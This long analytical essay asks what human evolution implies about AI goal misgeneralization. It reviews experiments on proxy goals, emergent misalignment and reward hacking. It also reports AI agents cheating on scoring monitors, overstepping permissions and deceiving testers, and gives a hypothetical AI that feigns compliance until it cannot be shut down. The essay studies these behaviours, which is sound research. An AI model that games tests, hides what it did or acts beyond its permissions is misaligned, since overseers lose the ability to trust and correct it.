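In contrast, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training's preference for simple solutions helps capable behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behaviour. It also argues that an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want is not the main obstacle. This answers much of Millidge's argument, which mostly supports the claim that an AI will understand human values, not that it will act on them. Millidge says he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent. He also warns that a powerful model trained hard against a weaker scoring network may find answers that the network wrongly rates highly.

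| | Soares | Millidge |
|---|---|---|
| Present models judge moral questions well | Expected, and little comfort | Expected, and a sign of what stronger models will do |
| An AI becomes able to do things far outside its training | Its acceptance of shutdown and other trained habits fail | Its sense of which outcomes are good still reaches further than its ability to bring them about |
| Likely source of failure | Nothing draws its goals towards its makers' goals | Developers choose the wrong values, or the AI exploits errors in the scoring network |

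Both men expect current models to do well on moral questions, so good scores there don't favour either view. METR found that models do worse than people at scoring the quality of philosophical arguments, which is weak evidence against Millidge because the task involves only judgment. But scoring an argument is a different skill from recognising that an outcome is harmful.

Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people approve each step, they can give feedback on every new option as it appears, and Millidge's argument is fairly strong. An AI that learns alone through many rounds will keep meeting options and ideas that nobody considered during its training, and its good motives would have to survive all of them. Byrnes leans pessimistic because he expects developers to build such systems. An AI chief executive, for example, would need to keep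 working out new things in areas nobody predicted.

Pope proposed a way to test part of this. He listed eight techniques for aligning models and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that none of the advances would make any of the techniques fail. Researchers could check this on pairs chosen at random from the 88 possible. He made an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure, which a new architecture might disrupt. One critic objected that all the listed advances produced models of broadly similar ability, so even 88 successes would reveal little about a much larger gain in ability.

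OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests more directly how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI gave a model extra training on documents meant to make it either more aligned or less aligned. The two versions behaved differently on tests close to that training, but the difference shrank as the tests became less similar to it, and there was no substantial difference in more realistic chats and tasks. OpenAI presents this as an early negative result about one kind of training, and the effects of other kinds may generalize further. The experiment also compared versions of the same model, so it doesn't show what happens to good behaviour when a model becomes much more capable.

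## What do experiments show about the goals networks learn?

In 2019 the agent that seeks red doors was a thought experiment. Researchers have since trained agents in very similar situations and have also looked for unwanted goals in large language models. These experiments test the claim about goals more directly than any evidence about apes does.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put coins in random places in new levels, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but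 it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This failure, which the 2019 paper warned of, is called goal misgeneralization. The system's skill carries over to a new situation, but the intended goal does not.

An agent can succeed often without having learned the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps of training. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A player that ignores coins still runs into many of them by accident, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

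When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. Randomizing its position in more levels increased this further.

A network could also keep following a proxy that worked somewhat less well than the intended goal. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The mouse still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. In the 2019 example, by contrast, the goals earned exactly the same reward.

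A third agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both choices fit its training, and the researchers could not have predicted which it would make.

The closest parallel to human evolution is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who make the comparison themselves. They trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests, rewarding it for each chest it opened, which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the keys displayed in its own inventory. Langosco and colleagues expect training to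 favour proxy goals that are simpler than the intended goal or are achieved more often, and the agent collected keys more often than it opened chests.

The CoinRun agent may not have had a single goal. Its training method has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then replaced the wall with one that the player could walk through. All 114 times the agent reached it, the agent kept moving right, away from the place its critic rated most highly. One training run had produced two proxies for the coin, the end wall in the critic and moving right in the actor.

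Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test for whether a system is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the system's path would be if the system were steering towards a target with how probable it would be if the system were carrying out fixed responses. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's old position came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had only memorized one route and got stuck elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds, so nobody can yet apply the test to a language model.

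### A wider catalogue

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects cases from several kinds of system. To count as goal misgeneralization under the paper's definition, a system must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, but its behaviour there must fit a different goal. The definition does not require the system to represent that other goal, let alone want it.

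| System | Intended goal | Goal its behaviour fitted | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in a world with monsters | Collect apples, avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Longer games, in which the monsters ran out |
| Tree-chopping agent | Chop sustainably | Chop as fast as possible | Its own skill at chopping |
| Gopher, a language model | Evaluate an expression with few questions | Ask something, then evaluate | Expressions with no unknowns |
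| Agent with a partner | Visit places in the rewarded order | Imitate the partner | A partner that took the wrong order |
| InstructGPT, a language model | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when harmful | Requests for harmful information |

The agent in the monster game trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on games of that length. Its training had contained the information it needed, since apples earned reward and shields never did. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which were long enough to include a period without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

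The tree-chopping agent never stopped learning, and it caused its own distribution shift, as Byrnes expects a capable AI to do. While it was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was competent, it usually felled every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time until it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not regrow once all of them were gone, the agent still felled them all, and no later learning could bring them back.

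The agent with a partner is the most striking case, because the researchers found the behaviour in an existing system and had not designed the task to produce it. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by copying an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and lost points at each mistake, although it could observe the penalties. An agent acting at random would have scored about zero. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, a failure of ability that did much less harm.

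Results from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, are weaker evidence of a learned goal. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknown quantities, and the model also handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded with a question about the value of 6. Shah and colleagues count this as a goal of querying the user at least once, but "habit" would describe the behavior just as well.

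These cases show that, in small agents, a correct training objective doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, since researchers built most of them to make the failure possible.

### Do trained networks search?

None of these results shows that the networks were mesa-optimizers. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can happen without it. For example, an agent can learn to run right without planning anything.

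The best evidence of planning inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez and colleagues (2019) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, to play the game. They gave it no planning program, yet it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

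*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) looked inside such a network for plans, defined as complete sequences of future actions. The researchers could read upcoming moves from the network's internal activity, and they could change what it did next by altering that activity. The second result matters because a network might contain information about its future moves without using it. Bush and colleagues (2025) made similar interventions and concluded that the network's method resembles a search from both ends of the problem.

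*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives a more mechanistic account. Certain channels of the network mark the direction it will push a box from each square. Learned connections extend these marks forward from the boxes and backward from the target squares until the two paths meet. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form.

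The planning found in the Sokoban network is fairly close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an inner optimizer, and training alone produced it. Their definition also requires the network to score alternative plans against an objective it explicitly represents, and it is less clear that this network does so. These studies also didn't find a wrong goal, since the network plans to put boxes on targets, which is what its trainers rewarded. Small networks have thus shown the two parts of the worry Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019 separately, inner search in Sokoban and a misplaced goal in CoinRun. Sokoban is also very hard to play without looking ahead, so we can't infer from this result how often planning arises elsewhere.

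### Narrow training with broad effects

With language models, researchers have mostly studied how training on one subject changes behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned finished models, which means they trained them further on a limited set of examples. In these, an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models trained this way can become broadly misaligned on open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as those about power, harm or social views. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a security class.

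Later researchers produced the effect by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Training one very small add-on to a model's weights was enough to produce it.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then added a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model to the fine-tuned model while it ran. This cut the misaligned share to between 21% and 24% and raised the model's score on a test of honesty above the original's. The fine-tuned model had apparently kept the internal pattern that distinguishes honest answers, even though its behaviour had changed a great deal.

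Estimates of how common emergent misalignment is differ widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-source models and found it consistently in only two. It was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, and its severity correlated with model size (0.67). That is hard to reconcile with a 40.7% rate in a model with 70 billion parameters. Differences in training data and measurement may explain some of the gap. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when researchers rescored identical answers with a different judge or threshold. A single rate also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

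Researchers also disagree about whether developers can easily avoid the effect. In the study of 12 models, the models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Where stopping early was impossible, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules and found no strong run that reached a similar or lower training loss with better alignment. Both findings can be true if the loss keeps falling after the model has mostly learned the task. In that case, the misalignment would appear during the last, least useful part of training.

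Zhang and colleagues also found that they could predict how aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. What the model learned earlier therefore helps to determine how the new training generalizes. *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study, suggests that this is partly because the training strengthens features corresponding to an unsavoury character the model had already learned from text. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

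Emergent misalignment loosely supports the goals claim, because the examples of insecure code did not specify the broader behaviour that training on them produced. But it doesn't look much like the human case, in which desires for sugar and sex were proxies that went along with reproduction. A hostile opinion about human power is not a proxy for writing insecure code. The result looks more like a model inferring what sort of speaker would write such answers, and natural selection has no obvious equivalent.

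### Rewards for cheating

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, but developers can also reward bad behaviour by accident. This can happen through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its trainers did not intend. For instance, a coding model might make the tests pass without solving the problem.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a model about reward hacks, either in extra documents or in its prompt, and then trained it in coding environments used for Anthropic's real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals of its own, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still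 misbehaved in agentic tasks.

Three measures worked against the wider misalignment: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and, more surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but the wider misalignment did not follow. This agrees with the security-class result, where the same behaviour also generalized differently once the context made it permissible.

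This experiment is closer to the worry behind the analogy than the insecure code experiment was, because the model scored well by a method its trainers did not want and also acquired other unwanted dispositions. The remedy has no counterpart in evolution, because an animal cannot learn from natural selection what a reward is for. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model that seems repaired may pass the usual tests and still misbehave when the right cue appears.

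### Training known faults away

The most encouraging evidence about correction came from an August 2026 Anthropic paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking, in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor and saw its score.

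The score measures how much of the remaining gap a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its gap. For each fault, the agents worked on three to five tests at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 0.6 but its geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed while neglecting one test.

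For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always reduced the fault in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke it. Agents that worked on only one test did not find methods that generalized. Similarly, in the CoinRun experiments, variety in training improved generalization more than a correct score alone.

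Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison is uneven because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose ideas and could not revise them after seeing results, while the automated researchers' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues also say that it is not a direct comparison.

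The check on side effects was also coarse. A method failed only if its drop in general ability was clearly larger than chance, which in practice meant more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 points or more in five of them, but no drop was large enough to fail the check.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had already had some alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised its score on a behavioural audit to 65%, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

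The agents' own behavior gave some evidence for the claim about goals. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods. Most often an agent re-ran the same model hoping for a lucky score, but some copied a test's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The cheating did not affect the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

These results are evidence against inferring from humans that a trained system's faults will resist correction. However, the faults were ones that people had already identified and knew how to measure. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the situation closest to the one Soares worries about.

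### Ratings, audits and a model withheld

Developers now publish their own assessments of the risk from misalignment in their models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of its most capable general-access model as very low. By 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, kept the rating at low.

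Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases such a rating on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably mitigate much of the harm from lesser misalignment. The rating therefore doesn't measure the model's goals, and a model with somewhat wrong goals could still get a low rating. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their dispositions might change suddenly with scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for the rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and had only the internal version of the report to work from.

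Opus 5.5 scored better than any earlier model on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it is much less likely than recent models to overstep the boundaries it is given. Other results were mixed. Without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests in security tasks less often than any other model in the comparison.

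Audits like these have missed serious problems. During 2026, AI agents at more than one leading company took unauthorized actions, some of which affected outside organizations. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment that severe, and it has since added tests for that behaviour. Good audit scores are therefore evidence about the situations that auditors thought to test.

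OpenAI reached a less favourable verdict that month on its own GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance an agent's persistence against its limits.

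Soares predicts roughly this combination of greater ability and worse behaviour, though on a far larger scale. But testers noticed the problem and OpenAI withheld the model, and Soares doubts that this kind of correction will be possible in the dangerous case. OpenAI had not yet identified the cause. If training rewarded finished tasks more reliably than it penalized overstepping, the cause would be a poor training objective, and the case would provide little evidence about inner alignment.

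### What the analogy left open

Defenders of the analogy argued that a good score does not show which goals a system has learned long before anyone trained an agent to demonstrate this, and the experiments support them. But nobody could have predicted from human evolution and contraception that an agent would prefer a yellow gem to a red line, or that a model trained on insecure code would express contempt for people. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be simple and frequently rewarded, which is more useful for such predictions and is based on how learning algorithms work.

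The human case is also a poor guide to how far a trained system's goals will differ from its training objective. Hardly anyone aims at inclusive genetic fitness, which suggests a nearly complete mismatch. Results in trained systems have varied. One agent ignored the coin it was trained to collect, some fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers some of the time, and many others showed no consistent effect from the same sort of fine-tuning.

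The analogy is least informative about correction, because natural selection had no overseer who could try to correct the goals it produced. Correcting learned goals worked in CoinRun and in the August 2026 experiments, but those systems had no way to resist and, as far as anyone could tell, did not understand that they were being corrected.

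## How much can one historical case prove?

The CoinRun researchers could move the coin, train a new agent and see what changed, but nobody can rerun human evolution with ancestors who understood genes. People who use the evolution analogy have only one outcome to reason from, and some draw much stronger conclusions from it than others.

### Three uses of the same case

Some writers use the human case only to show that a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want other things. One example is enough to establish this. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more in 2019, and hedged even that in a footnote. A critic who in 2026 called the analogy's flaws irreparable had no objection to this use. But the example refutes only the claim that training always instils its objective, and is compatible with the claim that training usually does. Experiments with games involving coins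 and keys now show that such a mismatch can also occur in small networks, though humans remain the only example in a general intelligence.

Other writers use the case as evidence of how often a mismatch occurs. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* examines one such argument, that in the one case we have of a process creating general intelligence, the creature did not end up with its creator's target, and "therefore, alignment doesn't happen by default". If "by default" means "always", the conclusion follows. If it means "usually", one case isn't enough to support it. Yudkowsky's phrase "our one data point" has the same ambiguity. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir says he has empirical evidence for his pessimism, then cites human evolution, and Simplicia grimaces because she had expected evidence about AI.

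In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell also treats the case as evidence of how often such outcomes occur, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues from the absence of ruins left by earlier intelligent species.

Suppose we ignore these disputes and treat every powerful optimization process as a draw from one urn, with no prior idea of how many draws are mismatches. After *m* mismatches in *n* draws, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next draw is a mismatch as (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The estimate is 1/2 before any draws and 2/3 after one mismatch in one draw. So even on the generous assumption that evolution and AI training come from the same urn, one case raises the estimate only modestly.

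In his forecast of a sharp left turn, Soares also uses the case as a model of how a mismatch occurs. Byrnes's story of Ev is a model too. A model can be useful without being evidence, because it suggests what to look for, but it misleads if the thing modelled lacks a part the model depends on.

A single writer often moves between these three uses, as Soares did in 2022. Pope rejects all three, and he objects to using evolution even as an illustration of how fast AI might progress.

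### Which similarities have to hold

In an argument by analogy, people infer that a case they know less about, the target, shares a feature of one they know well, the source. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the Sun and rotate, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they had inhabitants.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for analogical inferences. Counting similarities doesn't work, because many are irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. Counting also invites bias,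 since an advocate will list similarities and a critic will list differences, as has often happened in the debate about evolution and gradient descent.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better approach in 1966. She distinguished the similarities between source and target, which she called horizontal relations, from the connections within each of them, which she called vertical relations. That the Earth and Mars both have moons is a horizontal relation. Whether having a moon helps a planet support life is a vertical one, and Reid's argument is weak because he had no good reason to think so. Hesse set three requirements:

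- The source and target share observable features.
- In the source, those features are causally connected with the feature that the argument carries over, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could exist in the target.
- The target is not known to lack anything essential to that connection.

Physicists once understood heat conduction by analogy with fluid flow. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

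Her requirements are somewhat too strict. Mathematicians reason by analogy where there are no causes at all. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning because it shared twelve properties with the electricity in his laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. Paul Bartha's "articulation model" of 2010 loosens the requirements. Under this model, one first states the connection in the source, which can be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. One then asks whether the target is known to lack anything that connection relies on, which Bartha calls a critical disanalogy. For example, suppose we know that the square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, and we wonder whether the cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways,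 but only the differences that affect the proof about squares matter.

Applied to the evolution analogy, this test eliminates most of the similarities and differences that the two sides list. What matters is why humans did not end up aiming at inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). Selection and training both change a system according to how it performs, without checking what it wants. If that was enough to produce the human result, the same connection exists in training, and the argument is good. If the result depended on a peculiarity of evolution, such as our ancestors having no concept of genes, then a language model's understanding of its makers' wishes is a critical difference. The example of grandchildren, which our ancestors did understand, suggests that the missing concept was not the whole cause, but nobody has shown what else was responsible.

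Bartha also limits the role of such an argument to showing that an idea deserves investigation, which is different from assigning it a probability. Charles Darwin made a similar claim in an 1860 letter, where he wrote that his own analogy between the breeding of domestic animals and natural selection made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and that the test was whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. By this standard the evolution analogy succeeded, since researchers went on to look for misplaced goals in networks and found some, but it doesn't follow that most trained systems will have them.

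Scientists sometimes generalize from one case. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argues that a single careful experiment can be enough when the experimenter controls the materials and has secure background knowledge. One case is also enough when we know every factor that determines a result. If year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history fix a used car's value to a buyer, we can infer that value from the price of another car that matches it on all six. Human evolution was not a controlled experiment, and nobody has a list of the factors that determine a trained mind's goals. The philosopher John Norton concludes that every analogy depends on particular facts about its target, which people have to investigate case by case. Bartha (2020) concedes that no universal formal schema for analogies exists. For AI, investigating those facts means studying training itself.

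### A worked example

For those who do want a probability, Bayes' theorem shows what the answer depends on. Let *H* be the claim that training usually yields goals unlike its objective, and let *E* be the human outcome, that people do not aim at IGF. Then

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*) *P*(*E* | *H*) / [*P*(*H*) *P*(*E* | *H*) + *P*(not *H*) *P*(*E* | not *H*)]

If we start at 50% for *H* and give the human outcome a 95% chance if *H* is true, the update depends on the outcome's chance if *H* is false, that is, if training usually does instil its objective. Someone who thinks evolution was an odd process, likely to miss in any case, might put that chance at 60%, which raises belief in *H* to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.30), or about 61%. Someone who thinks evolution was a typical optimizer, and should have hit its target if such processes usually do, might put it at 10%, which raises belief in *H* to 0.475/(0.475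 + 0.05), or about 90%.

| Chance of the human outcome if *H* is false | Belief in *H*, starting from 50% | Belief in *H*, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 61% | 15% |
| 10% | 90% | 51% |

The numbers are invented, but they show where the two people disagree. Both accept the same facts about condoms and sperm banks. They disagree about whether evolution's own peculiarities made the outcome likely, and more detail about human behaviour will not settle that.

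Adding other animals doesn't help much. Squirrels don't aim at IGF either, but the same process produced them, with the same kind of genome and the same lack of concepts, so whatever made evolution miss its target in one species probably made it miss in the others. If an independent process had also missed its target, with the same 95% and 60% chances, belief would rise from 61% to about 71%.

This calculation leaves out information because *E* states only the outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that a single proposition can contain all the information in an analogical argument. The result also depends on which outcome is chosen. If *E* were "humans became the most numerous great ape by far", Cannell could run the same calculation and get an answer that favours him.

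### Does the human case add anything?

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the usual lesson drawn from human evolution, that we should worry about AI training because humans do not care only about their genes. If humans did care only about their genes, the analogy would suggest that training tends to produce AI systems that care only about preserving their own parameters, and such systems would have obvious reasons to act badly. If that would be more worrying, it seems backwards to treat what we actually observe as a reason to worry more. The writer admitted that the argument felt a little sophistic.

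The puzzle depends on matching genes with parameters. If IGF corresponds to the training objective, humans who cared only about IGF would correspond to an AI that cares only about the objective. Whether such an AI is safe depends on the objective, and one that cared only about earning a high score might also be dangerous. The puzzle does expose a gap, because *H* is about mismatch, and an AI can be dangerous or harmless whether or not its goals match its training objective.

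Another participant replied that the worry never depended on the example of humans, because many goals can fit the same training, as with the maze agents. A system trained to answer truthfully wherever people can check might become truthful, or it might learn to be truthful only where people can check and lie elsewhere for purposes of its own. The participant wrote that the example of evolution hardly matters any more to anyone who thinks this way, except perhaps as an argument against someone who expects the simplest goal that fits the training to be the intended one.

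The writer accepted this general argument and asked more narrowly whether the fact that humans care about other things gives any *additional* reason for concern. Suppose the general argument alone has already brought someone to 90%. With the 95% and 60% figures, the human case raises that to about 93%. It matters more to someone who finds the general argument unconvincing, but that person may also doubt that evolution resembles training. The general argument also shows only that training leaves goals open. Concluding that the result will *usually* be wrong requires some further fact about which goals training favours.

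The writer suggested drawing broader lessons from human motives and used violence as an example. People who attacked others at random often died or became outcasts, so selection usually discouraged such attacks, though by high estimates the average ancestor killed about 0.25 people. Most people today find it very hard to kill and will give up a lot to avoid it, so selection instilled something close to what it rewarded. But the aversion sometimes gives way to strong incentives, a small minority barely have it, and it is weaker when the method is unfamiliar, as with a drone strike compared with a rock. The writer gave evolution a B-minus as a precedent for training AI systems not to murder.

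The other participant found this only slightly reassuring, because it would properly apply only to an AI trained in situations like our ancestors', with similar senses and a body. The same caution applies to alarming examples, so anyone who discounts the aversion to killing because an AI is not a primate should also discount the sweet tooth.

### Pope's rule for explained cases

Pope goes further, arguing that if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sudden rise, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting the pace of AI. He also argues that the mismatch between people's goals and inclusive genetic fitness is an easily predicted result of evolution's two-level process, and so is no evidence about AI.

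He illustrates the rule with a story about car makers. Engineers have built several prototypes, and none has caught fire. Someone warns that larger versions will explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing from this. They may still have to protect their own fuel tanks in a crash, but if they relied on EVO-Inc.'s crash data, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which wouldn't protect the fuel tank.

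Pope thinks a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by deliberately creating an inner optimizer whose objective leaves out human values, giving it about a billion times the optimization power of the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised.

One critic answered that this rule would exclude most reasoning from past cases. People partly understand the mechanism behind nearly any historical precedent, and that mechanism does not apply exactly to the new case, yet sceptics don't propose to discard all precedents. The critic also thought Pope's conditions too demanding, because it makes no difference whether a developer creates an inner optimizer on purpose, and an inner process could escape control with far less than a billionfold advantage. On EVO-Inc., the critic replied that if a leading car maker really had used landmines as hubcaps, that would be useful information about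 how far to trust companies to avoid obvious dangers.

The critic's main point was that if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years, and people mostly pursued their genetic fitness on purpose, everyone would take that as some reassurance about AI. What actually happened must therefore count as some evidence for concern.

If the chance that humans would not aim at inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) was 95% if *H* is true and 60% if it is false, then observing that they don't raises belief in *H* from 50% to about 61%. Observing that they do would have lowered it to about 11%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, 77.5% and 22.5%, the two results average exactly 50%, as Bayes' theorem requires. A result that most people would have expected can still be evidence, but it is weaker evidence than the surprising opposite would have been.

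Pope's rule therefore holds in the limiting case where evolution's peculiarities would have produced the human outcome whether or not *H* is true. The outcome is then equally likely either way, so belief in *H* doesn't change. But the rule requires a complete explanation. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the peculiarities explain everything, which makes the outcome 95% likely even if *H* is false, and otherwise accepts the 10% figure. The combined chance of the outcome if *H* is false is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%, and belief in *H* rises to about 55%. A good but uncertain explanation therefore weakens the evidence for *H* without eliminating it. For human abilities, 80% seems high because the history of culture is still in dispute.

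### Sotala's weak and strong versions

Kaj Sotala, who objected to calling inclusive genetic fitness the target of selection, later decided that he had conflated two arguments. He accepts the weak version, that a behaviour or goal a process created for some purpose will keep operating when its consequences no longer serve that purpose. So developers who train an AI to pursue a goal in one context have no particular reason to expect it to pursue the intended goal once the context changes enough.

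According to the strong version of the analogy, humans now do things completely disconnected from what selection favoured, so we have strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its goal until it is practically unrecognizable. Sotala rejects this. He thinks it requires that selection had a single consistent target for humans to depart from, and that humans now behave quite unlike their ancestors, whereas he sees mostly the same drives in different proportions. The weak version leaves open how far an AI would stray.

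The commenter he was answering replied that the weak version is the whole argument, and that it is enough for inner misalignment and even for a very sharp left turn. Some drives, such as blinking, are almost the same as the behaviour itself. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, specify almost nothing about how to satisfy them, so people have to reason it out. When the facts change, people's actions can change completely while the drive stays the same. For nearly all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, very suddenly by evolutionary standards, people set up international bodies and eliminated smallpox, and an outside observer might have thought they had acquired a new drive.

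An AI might likewise want something worthless from the beginning, such as tiny metallic squiggles. While people could switch it off, it would make them happy so that it could get squiggles later. Once they could no longer switch it off, the same goal would lead it to kill them.

Sotala answered that people can behave in drastically new ways without abandoning their old values. People in the distant past would have understood the campaign against smallpox and might have cheered for the doctors. A tribal warrior would find office life contemptible, but Sotala thinks he might come to accept it if he saw that it offered other ways to earn love, respect and power. Sotala thinks people would generally be happy with the result if an AI carried its drives into new situations as humans have.

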